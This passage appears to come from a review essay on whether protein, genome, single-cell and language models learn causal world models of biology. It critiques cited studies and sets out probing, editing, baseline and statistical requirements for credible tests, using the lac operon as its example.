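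ESM-2 therefore contains accurate information about a physical property that its training data did not explicitly include. The linear model's score shows that much of this information is available from simple correlations between pairs of positions. All the test proteins had more than 1,000 known relatives, which makes co-evolution easier to detect.

### Folding physics or stored motifs?

ESM-2's accuracy in predicting a protein's shape depends strongly on how many related proteins were in its training data. A model that had learned the physics of folding should predict the shape equally well with few or many of them.

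Zhang and colleagues found further evidence in isoforms, which are variants of a protein made from the same gene. They chose 18 that lack part of a folded region. One variant of human myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle, lacks two of the full protein's helices. ESMFold, which converts ESM-2's embeddings into three-dimensional structures, predicted that the rest would keep almost exactly the same shape as in the full protein. The average deviation was 0.81 ångströms, less than the length of a typical chemical bond.

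That shape is implausible because it exposes a patch of water-repelling amino acids that the missing helices normally cover. The shortened chain would more likely be unfolded. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has measured the real structures of these variants, so the test relies on what chemists would expect. AlphaFold2, which was trained on known structures, made the same mistake, so masked prediction can't be the only cause.

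To find out what ESM-2 uses instead of physics, the researchers hid all of a protein's sequence except two 11-amino-acid segments that touch each other in the folded protein. They then revealed more of the sequence next to the segments until the trained contact predictor found the contact again. For segments more than 100 positions apart, the predictor recovered half the contacts once 30 amino acids were visible on the outer side of each segment. Revealing neighbouring amino acids was about 2.5 times as effective as revealing amino acids at random.

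The contacts often returned suddenly. In SusD, a bacterial protein that binds starch, the model predicted no contact between two helices when 13 neighbouring amino acids were visible on each side, but the full contact when 14 were. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 recognises short motifs and has stored which pairs of motifs touch. They acknowledge that the visible stretch might instead have helped the model recognise the whole protein, though it clearly didn't need to see all of it.

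They also estimated how much storage this would take. A protein of 256 amino acids has 32,640 pairs of positions, and each pair has 400 combinations of amino acids. Storing every combination for 20,000 protein families would take about 261 billion numbers. Storing only the contacts would take about 4 billion, assuming four contacts per position and counting each contact once. ESM-2 improves little beyond about 3 billion parameters, which is roughly what we would expect if it stored mainly the contacts. Sharing motifs between families would reduce the total further.

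ESM-2's stored pairs resemble the many local rules that Othello-GPT uses to track the board. They give the right contacts for most familiar proteins, and they reflect physics indirectly because physics determined which proteins survived. But they give the wrong answer after an intervention, the removal of two helices. ESM-2 therefore has detailed relational knowledge of protein sequences, although its errors on the isoforms are evidence against it having a causal model of folding.

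### Related species in a DNA model

Evo 2 is a better comparison for chatbots because it predicts the next nucleotide from the ones before it (*Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*). It could predict DNA better if it inferred which species a sequence came from. *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025), by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, examined whether the model's activations also reflect how species are related.

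The researchers used more than 2,400 species of bacteria from a database where the distance between two species is based on mutations in 120 shared genes. They chose stretches of 4,000 nucleotides at random from each genome, covering about 5% of it. They did not compare the same gene in related species, because similar inputs produce similar activations in any network. They averaged the activations at layer 24 of 32 from the second half of each stretch to get one embedding per species.

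They then trained a linear projection from these embeddings to ten dimensions, so that the angles between species would match their evolutionary distances. On the species used for training, predicted and true distances correlated at 0.98. When they left whole branches of the tree out of training, the correlation on those branches was lower, about 0.9, so the projection also works on groups of bacteria it wasn't fitted to.

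The random sampling prevents the model from relying on similar copies of one gene, but related species also resemble each other in the overall composition of their DNA. Some genomes contain more G and C than others, and species differ in which three-letter codes they use most often for the same amino acid. Goodfire's researchers could predict a species' position in the ten-dimensional space with a correlation of about 0.9, using just the frequencies of the 340 possible sequences of one to four nucleotides in its genome.

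Li and colleagues' standard for a learned world model applies here because a simple calculation on the input might reveal nearly as much about relatedness as the activations do. Fitting the same ten-dimensional projection to the 340 frequencies would show how much Evo 2 adds. Goodfire reports neither that comparison nor one with an untrained network.

Labels in the training data may also have helped Evo 2 learn how species are related. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the result, describes labels inserted into the DNA that give the species' place in the tree of life. NVIDIA's *Evo2 Recipe*, a software guide, lists an option to exclude these labels from the loss. A network trained with that option isn't trained to predict the labels, but it could still learn which kinds of DNA tend to follow them.

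The reproduction found the same pattern, but it was much weaker, with a correlation of 0.50 for the ten-dimensional projection across 2,458 species, compared with Goodfire's 0.98. The researchers, who had less than five days, suspect the main reason is that they took their species from three files instead of sampling evenly across the tree. Goodfire reports 0.98 for species used in training, and the reproduction's 0.50 is also for such species, so the researchers' other suggestion, that Goodfire's figure came from branches left out of training, can't explain the gap.

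Evo 2 most plausibly infers something like a genome's style, which is closely related to ancestry. Goodfire didn't edit the representation to see whether the DNA predictions changed, so we don't know how much the model uses it. Even if it does, a model can represent that two bacteria are related without representing how either of them works.

### An atlas of two cell models

Models trained on single-cell data are more relevant to gene regulation, such as that of the lac operon, because their data record which genes are active together. For *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer of two such models, Geneformer and scGPT. Each Geneformer autoencoder had 4,608 features, of which 32 could be active for any one gene in a cell.

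To interpret a feature, Kendiukhov listed the 20 genes that activated it most and checked whether the list overlapped with known groups of genes more than expected by chance. The groups came from five databases of pathways, protein interactions and regulation. The top genes for one feature included CDK1 and CDC20, which help control cell division. At least one known group matched 52.4% of the 82,525 features in Geneformer and 31.0% of the 24,527 features in scGPT.

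The features also form clusters with recognisable themes, such as metabolism and immune signalling. This is good evidence that both models organise genes in a biologically sensible way. It is less clear how much the models added, because the expression of genes in the same pathway often rises and falls together. Simple clustering of the raw measurements would therefore also produce many matching groups, though Kendiukhov doesn't report how many.

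Two of the atlas's more striking figures depend heavily on how Kendiukhov calculated them. He says that Geneformer compresses at least 82,525 concepts into 1,152 dimensions, or more than 70 per dimension, but he counts the concepts across 18 layers, each with its own 1,152 dimensions. Within a layer, the ratio is about 4, which he set when he chose the autoencoder's size. He also reports that a standard linear method missed 99.8% of the features, because they didn't line up with any of its 50 main directions. Fifty directions can line up closely with only a few of the thousands of features, which point in nearly independent directions, so a figure close to 100% was almost inevitable.

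Kendiukhov also tested whether Geneformer uses the features by switching off 50 of them, one at a time, at layer 11. For the typical feature, the model's output changed 2.36 times as much for genes in the feature's known group as for other genes. Part of this difference comes from the method, because switching off a feature has no direct effect on genes for which it was already inactive. The same experiment on scGPT found almost no difference (a ratio of 0.98), but Kendiukhov had to give every gene the same expression value, which probably weakened the effect.

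### Which objective did Geneformer train on?

The atlas lists Geneformer's training objective as next-token prediction and its training data as about 30 million cells. Both are wrong for the 316-million-parameter version that Kendiukhov studied. In *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) report that they trained this version on about 104 million cells using masked prediction, with 15% of each cell's genes hidden. The original Geneformer, from 2021, was trained on the 30 million cells. *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, an independent evaluation, also describes Geneformer and scGPT as masked models.

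The error removes one of the atlas's arguments but doesn't affect its measurements. Both models fill in hidden parts of their input, but Kendiukhov describes one as predicting the next token, and he treats the similarities between the models as more impressive because of this supposed difference. His results also aren't direct evidence about next-token prediction, so they can't directly support conclusions about chatbots.

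Chen and colleagues excluded cancer cells and immortalised cell lines from training, because mutations may have changed what the genes in those cells do. This matters more for the atlas than the previous detail, because Kendiukhov's perturbation test uses K562, an immortalised line from a patient with leukaemia.

### Looking for regulation

A transcription factor is a protein that switches other genes on or off, as the lac repressor does. Kendiukhov tested whether Geneformer's features reflect which transcription factors control which genes. He used data from an earlier experiment that reduced the expression of individual genes in K562 cells, and chose 100 of those genes, including 48 transcription factors. For each gene, he compared the features in 20 altered cells with those in unaltered cells. A transcription factor passed if the features that changed were associated with its known targets.

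At least one feature changed for 92 of the 100 genes, so the model did represent the altered cells differently. But only 3 of the 48 factors (6.2%) passed, far below the 30% Kendiukhov had set as the criterion for success. He then trained new autoencoders on a mixture of K562 cells and cells from immune tissue, kidney and lung. This time 5 factors passed, but none were among the original 3.

Results this low could easily be due to chance. If each of the 48 factors were tested once at the usual 5% threshold, we would expect two or three to pass even if the features contained no information about regulation.

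Changing the autoencoder's training data hardly helped, but that is too little evidence for Kendiukhov's conclusion that the limit is Geneformer itself. The altered cells in the second test were still K562 cells, a kind that Geneformer's training had excluded. Only 2.5 features changed per gene on average, so each factor had few chances to pass, and the database of known targets is incomplete. The test also needs a positive control that checks how often the genes whose measured expression changed in the same 20 cells match the database. If they rarely matched either, the low score would reflect the data and not the model.

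A second paper by the same researcher, *Multi-Dimensional Spectral Geometry of Biological Knowledge in Single-Cell Transformer Representations* (Kendiukhov, 2026), is more favourable. It examines where scGPT places genes relative to each other. These positions separated 51 transcription factors from 144 genes that are only targets, with an AUC of 0.744. They were much less useful for identifying which factor controls which gene. The AUC for real pairs against false ones was 0.602 at the first layer, and the difference was no longer significant in the last three layers.

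Some of the information about gene pairs remained after Kendiukhov removed the effect of genes being active together, so scGPT may have learned a little about regulation itself. The result needs independent confirmation because it came from an automated search that tested 183 hypotheses. Even with the controls the search included, testing that many hypotheses will usually produce some findings that don't replicate.

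Chen and colleagues also report that, without further training, the largest Geneformer distinguished the targets of one factor, NOTCH1, from other genes better than simpler methods trained for the task. The model can therefore help to find a factor's targets, but a model could do this by recognising that the targets resemble each other, without representing that NOTCH1 controls them.

### Simple baselines for perturbations

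A more direct test is to have a model predict the effect of a perturbation. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared several deep models, including scGPT, with very simple methods. The simple methods did as well or better.

One of these methods predicts the effect of perturbing two genes by adding up the effects of perturbing each one:

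$$\Delta_{AB} = \Delta_A + \Delta_B$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in every gene's expression on a logarithmic scale. The method uses no knowledge of biology and can't predict an interaction between the two genes. If a deep model fails to beat this method, its predictions are no evidence that the model represents how genes work together.

The lac operon is a case where a better model should outperform the additive method. Expression is low in a culture with glucose and no lactose. Adding lactose alone or removing glucose alone leaves it low, so the additive method predicts that doing both will too. Doing both actually makes expression high. Such cases are the most informative in a perturbation dataset, but if they are rare, they have little effect on an average score.

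Other researchers replied that the metrics were at fault, and that several deep models do beat the baselines on better-calibrated ones. The objection has force, because mean squared error can rank a model that finds every responding gene below a method that predicts no change. Suppose a perturbation changes 100 of 10,000 genes by 1 unit each. Predicting no change gives a mean squared error of 0.010. A model that predicts all 100 changes exactly, but is wrong by 0.11 on each of the other 9,900 genes, has an error of 0.012.

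A calibrated metric should score a prediction known to be good, such as a repeat of the same experiment, clearly better than an uninformative one, such as the average response to all perturbations. Giving more weight to the genes that responded is one way to achieve this, but with too much weight the metric misses errors on the other genes. For example, if 100 genes each changed by 1 unit and only those genes counted, a model could get a perfect score by predicting that every gene changes by 1 unit.

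The two sides' findings are largely compatible, because a deep model may contain real information about a perturbation that a crude metric hides, and still do no better than a linear method that uses similar information. Beating the average response shows only that a model has learned something specific to the perturbation. Evidence of a causal model would require it to predict accurately where the effects don't simply add up, on a metric that also penalises false alarms.

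### Cells written as sentences

C2S-Scale connects these models with language models. Researchers at Google and Yale built it by further training Gemma, a family of Google language models, on cell sentences, the same kind of ranked gene lists that Zhao and colleagues used. It is therefore trained to predict the next token in text, but much of that text records measurements.

The researchers used C2S-Scale to look for drugs that would make tumours more visible to the immune system. Cells display fragments of their proteins, called antigens, on their surface, and immune cells can attack a tumour cell if they recognise its antigens. The researchers wanted a drug that would increase this display only where a low level of interferon, an immune signal, was already present. C2S-Scale predicted that silmitasertib, which blocks the enzyme CK2, would do this.

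In laboratory tests on human cells, silmitasertib alone did not affect antigen display, a low dose of interferon increased it modestly, and the two together increased it much more. The additive method can't predict this kind of interaction, and the prediction came before the experiment, so the result is better evidence than most benchmark scores.

This is still a single success, so it gives no error rate. The source of the prediction is also uncertain, because Gemma had already trained on a large amount of ordinary text, which may have included papers on CK2, interferon and antigens. Such papers could have made this combination a reasonable guess even if nobody had published it. Running the same search with the original Gemma model, and with the cell sentences shuffled, would help show whether the measurements mattered. Fang and colleagues' shuffling test suggests that the model makes some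 use of the measurements, at least when it names cell types.

### Why training on cells rewards association

The weak results on regulation are less surprising given what the loss measures. Cai and colleagues describe the patterns that single-cell models extract as groups of genes whose expression rises and falls together. Suppose that in 100 cells, genes A and B are both on in 40, both off in 40, only A is on in 10, and only B is on in 10. If A is on, a model should predict that B is on with probability 40/50, or 0.8. If B is on, it should predict the same probability for A. The average loss is then about 0.50 whichever gene the model predicts from the other.

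Training on undisturbed cells can't favour the right answer, because the loss is the same whether A switches on B or B switches on A. Silencing A should distinguish the two, reducing the share of cells with B on from 50% to 20% if A switches on B, but leaving it at 50% if B switches on A. Next-token prediction wouldn't help, because it also depends only on how often each combination of genes occurs.

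Sometimes a regulator's expression isn't even correlated with that of its targets. *E. coli* makes the lac repressor at a fairly steady rate with or without lactose, because lactose changes the repressor's activity rather than its amount. In measurements of gene expression, the operon's own genes would rise and fall together while the repressor gene stayed almost constant. A model could predict this data very well by grouping the operon's genes and ignoring the gene that controls them.

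Kendiukhov suggests adding perturbation prediction to the original training, which would reward models for learning gene regulation. Text models already train on papers that report the results of many perturbations, so if Geneformer hasn't learned regulation, that is weak evidence that a text model hasn't.

The successes of protein and genome models don't carry over easily to models trained on scientific text. ESM-2 learned about contacts between residues because natural selection left traces of them in millions of sequences, and papers contain no comparable record for most of what they describe. The two kinds of model are similar in how they learn. ESM-2 seems to have stored pairs of motifs rather than the physics of folding, and Evo 2 may have picked up a genome's style more than its ancestry. A text model could also lower its loss by storing which genes and effects tend to appear together,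 even though its training data describe the experiments that would separate cause from association.

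## What a credible test of a biological world model would require

A model can pass any single test of a world model for the wrong reason. Probes can find information that a network barely uses. Models that almost always choose legal moves may still treat equivalent states differently, and BioReason named diseases just as accurately when researchers shuffled its DNA input. But these tests have different weaknesses, so they are much stronger together. The table lists five requirements for a credible test, the claim each one supports, and the rival explanation it rules out.

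| Requirement | Claim it supports | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| States and transitions named before testing | none alone, but the other four depend on it | the researcher picked whichever states happened to fit |
| Probe scores above control tasks, untrained networks and co-mention baselines | relational knowledge, and part of a state model | the probe did the work, or the words gave the answer away |
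| Edits that change the right predictions and no others | state model | the network holds the information without using it |
| Same answers for different descriptions of one state | state model | the answers depend on the wording |
| Correct predictions for interventions performed after the training cut-off | causal model | the model remembered the result, or the result was easy to guess |

### Naming the states and the limits

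A researcher who looks for a state after seeing the results will often find one that fits. If a network represents nothing about a cell and the researcher tests 20 independent candidate variables at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The researcher should therefore write down the states, the transitions and the pass mark before running the test.

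For the simplified lac operon, that means listing its six states and what each intervention does to each of them. If measurements show that the list is incomplete, as they would for cells whose response to TMG depends on their history, the researcher can add the missing variable. The revised version then needs new test data.

The researcher should also say where the model is supposed to work. Cai and colleagues propose that developers release each biological foundation model with a "boundary statement". It would record the species, assays and conditions in the training data, the tokens and input length, the training objective, the benchmark results (including comparisons with simple baselines), and the methods of analysis under which those results hold. An AI agent could read the statement before deciding whether to use the model. *PRAXIS-VirtualCell* (2026), which describes software for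 simulated cell experiments, argues that such a system should separate supported predictions from extrapolations and from questions it can't answer.

Boundary statements would be harder to write for chatbots, because developers rarely publish the training text. The statements also have to be written before the test, because no result would count against the model if a developer could declare each failure outside the boundary afterwards.

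### Probing for a fact that the text only implies

For the lac operon, a probe could test whether the model represents if a strain has a working repressor. The test descriptions should imply the answer without stating it. Suppose two strains express the operon strongly on glycerol, which is neither lactose nor glucose. One lacks the repressor, and the other has a damaged repressor-binding site in its DNA. Adding a working copy of the repressor gene lowers expression in the first strain but has no effect in the second, because the repressor still can't bind.

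One description might read, "The extra gene lowered expression in strain A but not in strain B." A second description swaps A and B. Both contain the same words, so a classifier that only counts words can't determine whether strain A lacks a repressor. If a probe succeeds on these descriptions, co-mention can't explain its success.

The researcher should also train the same probe on an untrained network. For the control task, the researcher could assign a random label to each pair of strain name and sentence pattern.

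Li and colleagues call a world model "emergent" only if a simple function can't read it from the network's output, so the choice of question matters. If the prompt asks whether strain A has a repressor, a network about to answer correctly must contain the answer, so finding it there wouldn't show an emergent world model. It would be better to ask whether expression will be high in a particular medium, which depends on glucose as well as the repressor.

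### Editing the repressor's state

Suppose a language model reads about ordinary cells living on glycerol, with no lactose or glucose. Without changing the text, a researcher edits the model's activations so that they represent cells with no working repressor. The table shows the answers that the simplified operon implies before and after the edit. The last three answers should stay the same.

| Question | Before | After |
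|---|---|---|
| Is expression of the operon high? | no | **yes** |
| Do colonies turn blue on X-gal? | no | **yes** |
| Would adding lactose raise expression? | yes | **no** |
| Would adding glucose lower expression? | no, it is already low | **yes** |
| Would an extra repressor gene lower expression? | no, it is already low | **yes** |
| Does the medium contain lactose? | no | no |
| Can the activator work? | yes | yes |
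| Would adding tryptophan reduce expression of the genes that make tryptophan? | yes | yes |

The tryptophan question tests whether the edit is specific. *E. coli* controls its tryptophan genes with a different repressor, so an edit that changed this answer would have altered more than the lac repressor.

The researcher should report separately how many of the five answers that should change did so correctly, and how many of the other three stayed the same. An edit that does nothing would get all three of the second group right but none of the first five. Six of the eight correct answers after the edit are "yes", so an edit that made the model say "yes" to everything would get 75% of them right. Rephrasing some of the questions so that half the correct answers are "no" would remove this shortcut.

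A more demanding test repeats the edit on cells with glucose. Expression should stay low because the activator is still inactive, but the answer to "Would removing the glucose raise expression?" should change from "no" to "yes". An edit that only makes the word "high" more likely would wrongly change the prediction about present expression.

The expected result also depends on exactly which state the researcher edits. "The repressor is off the DNA at the moment" differs from "the cell has no working repressor" because, in a cell without lactose, a working repressor that came off the DNA would soon bind again. The first edit should therefore affect the predictions only briefly. Editing the binding site instead should give the same answers as in the table, except that an extra repressor gene would make no difference.

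Random edits of the same size are a useful control, as in the experiments on hospital notes. A model that passes uses its representation of the repressor much as Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board. Several of the questions are about interventions, but textbooks describe all of these mutants, so success would be stronger evidence for a state model than for a causal one.

### Describing the same state in different ways

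Biologists can describe a cell with no working lac repressor by its mutation (a deletion of *lacI*, the repressor gene), by the protein it lacks, or by the results of experiments. A language model should predict the same behaviour from each description. It should also distinguish the two strains whose descriptions use identical words.

The pattern of a model's errors gives information that accuracy alone does not. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions with 90% accuracy under each of two wordings. If its errors on the two wordings are unrelated, it will give the same answer to both 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If it uses a consistent but partly wrong representation of the state, it will give the same answer to both nearly 100% of the time. Accuracy is the same in both cases, but we would expect only the second pattern from a state model with some wrong facts in it.

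*From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) suggests another easy check, which is to count the predictions that break known rules. The paper mainly discusses models that generate video, where realistic images can hide impossible events, and fluent explanations can hide errors in the same way. For example, a model would break a known rule if it predicted that cells without the gene for the enzyme that cleaves X-gal turn blue on X-gal. But biological rules often have exceptions. Chen and Zhu give a tumour that shrinks without treatment as an example of an impossible event, though doctors have documented rare cases of this.

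### Predicting interventions nobody has tried

To rule out recall, researchers can ask the model for its predictions and publish a time-stamped copy of them before running the experiments. This is safer than relying on publication dates. The lac operon is too well known for this test, so researchers would need to use a small circuit with few published mutants.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) proposes a similar test for artificial environments. An agent first explores an environment without rewards, then has to reach a goal in an altered version of it. For bacteria, the altered version could be a strain that nobody has built. The test depends only on the agent's behavior, so researchers could use it on commercial models whose activations they can't see.

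Interpreting a good score still requires careful statistics. Suppose researchers reduce the expression of some genes and measure the expression of others, called readouts. A language model whose training ended before any of the experiments took place predicts whether the readout will change for each of 400 pairs of a perturbed gene and a readout.

| Method (invented results) | Correct answers | Accuracy |
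|---|---|---|
| Always guess the majority answer, "no change" | 220 | 55% |
| Co-mention baseline | 252 | 63% |
| Language model | 272 | **68%** |

The 95% interval for the model's accuracy is

$$0.68 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{400}} = 0.68 \pm 0.046$$

or about 63.4% to 72.6%. It lies just above 63%, so it is tempting to say that the model beat the co-mention baseline. But the baseline's score is also an estimate, with an interval of about 58.3% to 67.7%. If the two methods had answered separate sets of 400 questions, the difference would be 5 points with a margin of 6.6, which includes zero.

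A paired comparison is better because both methods answered the same questions. Questions that both got right or both got wrong don't help to separate them. Let b be the number that only the model got right and c the number that only the baseline got right, out of n questions. The difference in accuracy and its 95% interval are

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

In the example, b − c must be 20. If b is 50 and c is 30, the interval runs from 0.6 to 9.4 points, so the model is probably better. If b is 90 and c is 70, it runs from −1.2 to 11.2 points, so the result is inconclusive. The accuracy scores are the same in both cases, so researchers need to report b and c as well.

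This calculation assumes that the 400 pairs are independent. If they come from 20 perturbed genes with 20 readouts each, misunderstanding one gene can cause many wrong answers. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between results for the same perturbed gene, the 400 pairs would provide about as much information as 138 independent pairs (400 / 2.9). The interval of 0.6 to 9.4 points would then widen to about −2.4 to 12.4. Testing more perturbed genes with fewer readouts each would narrow it.

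### What a win would leave open

A model could clearly beat the co-mention baseline without having learned anything about the particular perturbations. In the invented example, suppose half the pairs have readouts that respond to 63% of perturbations and the other half have readouts that respond to 27%, which gives the required overall rate of 45%. A rule that predicts "change" for the first half and "no change" for the second is right 68% of the time, as often as the language model, without using the identity of the perturbed gene.

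*Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found this problem when testing methods that ask a language model to reason about whether a drug or genetic change will alter a gene's expression. In one set of drug experiments on melanoma cells, the correct answer was "yes" 29.0% of the time, but a model given a standard prompt could nearly always find a plausible link between the drug and the gene, and it said "yes" to 92.1% of the questions it answered.

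A baseline that used only how often each gene had responded to other perturbations often matched or beat the language models on overall scores. Yuan and colleagues therefore also scored the predictions separately for each readout gene. The baseline cannot do better than chance on this measure, because it gives each gene the same score for every perturbation. The language models also scored close to chance.

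The researchers then gave the language models measured results for related perturbations, grouped by whether each had changed the gene, and the models' predictions improved. But a weighted vote among the related perturbations, without a language model, raised the average AUC per gene from 0.5 to 0.703 across four cell lines. A credible test should therefore include this vote as a baseline whenever a language model has access to such results.

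A model that beats all these baselines might still just be better at using textual associations. The strongest evidence would come from cases where association and mechanism lead to different answers, if researchers choose those cases in advance and score them separately.

### When another model is the judge

Laboratory experiments are slow, so some researchers use biological models to judge a language model's answers. In *rbio1*, a 2025 workshop paper, Istrate, Milletari and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to predict whether reducing one gene's expression would change another's. Where they had no measurement, they rewarded each answer according to the probability a biological model assigned to it, a method they call "soft verification".

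The paper describes the judges as "biological world models" and "approximate oracles". In the main experiments, the judge was a two-layer neural network with 64 hidden units, trained on measurements from three human cell lines and used to judge answers about a fourth. The network may well be a useful predictor, but the paper doesn't test whether it has a world model in any of the three senses used here.

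On the PerturbQA benchmark, which uses real measurements, the language model trained with this kind of judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.855. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on pairs with an effect and on pairs without one, so guessing gives 0.5. Training with rewards based on real measurements gave 0.883, and the original Qwen model scored 0.522. The training clearly worked, but the table of results doesn't include the judge's own score. The language model may only have learned to put the judge's predictions into words if the judge also scores 0.855, but it contributed something of its own if the judge scores much lower.

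Another useful baseline would use the result for the same two genes in the other cell lines as its prediction, when such a result exists. The judge may have seen many of these pairs in training.

As Cai and colleagues point out, the language model also learns the judge's errors. If the judge gives a probability of 0.8 to an effect that an experiment would not find, training rewards the language model for predicting that effect. *Reasoning with cells*, Biohub's announcement of the model, acknowledges that soft rewards risk producing an inaccurate model. The team checked for this by comparing the model with other language models. It predicted better than they did, but the comparison does not show which of the judge's mistakes it learned. To find out, researchers could collect pairs on which the judge is wrong and count how often the trained model gives the same wrong answer.

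The model's written explanations can't replace this check. *DC-W2S* (2026), which proposes training methods that score each step of biological reasoning, warns that rewarding only outcomes can produce correct answers from flawed steps. A judge used in testing needs as much scrutiny as one used in training. Researchers should compare its scores with the results of real experiments under the conditions where they plan to use it, and keep those results out of its training data.

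### Is the standard too strict?

Human biologists also have partial and inconsistent models. An expert on bacterial genes may know little about the immune system, and may answer a reworded question differently. It would be unfair to conclude from a few mistakes that a language model has no world model.

The standard applies to one biological system and one claim at a time. A model that passes the probing test but fails the others may still have relational knowledge. Li and colleagues allow for approximate world models, and suggest that many networks combine a world model with cruder rules. In their view, an imperfect match is evidence for a world model that explains only part of the network's behaviour. The requirement that edits change "every" relevant prediction should have a tolerance set in advance, because overlapping representations make some side effects likely.

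Researchers could set these tolerances by giving biologists the same questions. If the biologists contradict themselves on 8% of reworded questions, it makes little sense to fail a model for contradicting itself on 5%. The test would still need baselines, because a biologist can also get a multiple-choice question right by recognising a drug's name.

A harder version of the objection is that we judge whether biologists understand an operon by what they say and do, without intervening in their brains, so it may seem arbitrary to demand evidence from inside a network. One reply is that we know more about how people usually reach their answers, and no person has read millions of papers, so recall is a less likely explanation for a biologist's success on an unfamiliar problem.

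The internal tests also partly substitute for experiments that are impractical to run. Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that behaviour alone could reveal a causal model, but only across a wide range of interventions, and biologists can usually test just a few. Probes and edits can indicate whether a model's success on those few comes from something that should carry over to the rest. If a commercial model's activations are inaccessible, the claim that it has learned a causal model has to rest on a larger and more varied set of new interventions.

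### Does useful prediction need a world model?

Many users care only whether a prediction is right. In May 2026, Biohub released a set of protein models that it describes as "a world model of protein biology" (Axios, *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins*, 2026). Biohub reports that 36% to 88% of its designs for one type of small binding protein attached to their targets in laboratory tests, as did 15% to 29% of its antibody-based designs. A drug company could use these designs whether or not the models represent how proteins work.

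This objection is correct about usefulness. Suppose 5% of candidate genes affect a disease, and a co-mention model can pick out a group in which 15% do. A laboratory that tests 100 genes from that group can expect 15 successes instead of 5. The company or laboratory needs a reliable success rate under its own conditions, and a boundary statement would help it more than a debate about world models.

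Calling a model a world model suggests that it will work even where nobody has measured its success rate. A hit rate for binding proteins doesn't show that a model can predict what happens when a cell loses one of its own proteins. A co-mention model that works well for much-studied genes may fail on a newly discovered one. Developers who want users to rely on a model in such cases need evidence that it has learned something that still holds there, and the five requirements are a way to get that evidence. Developers who claim only a measured success rate can skip most of the requirements, but they should still compare that rate with a simple baseline.
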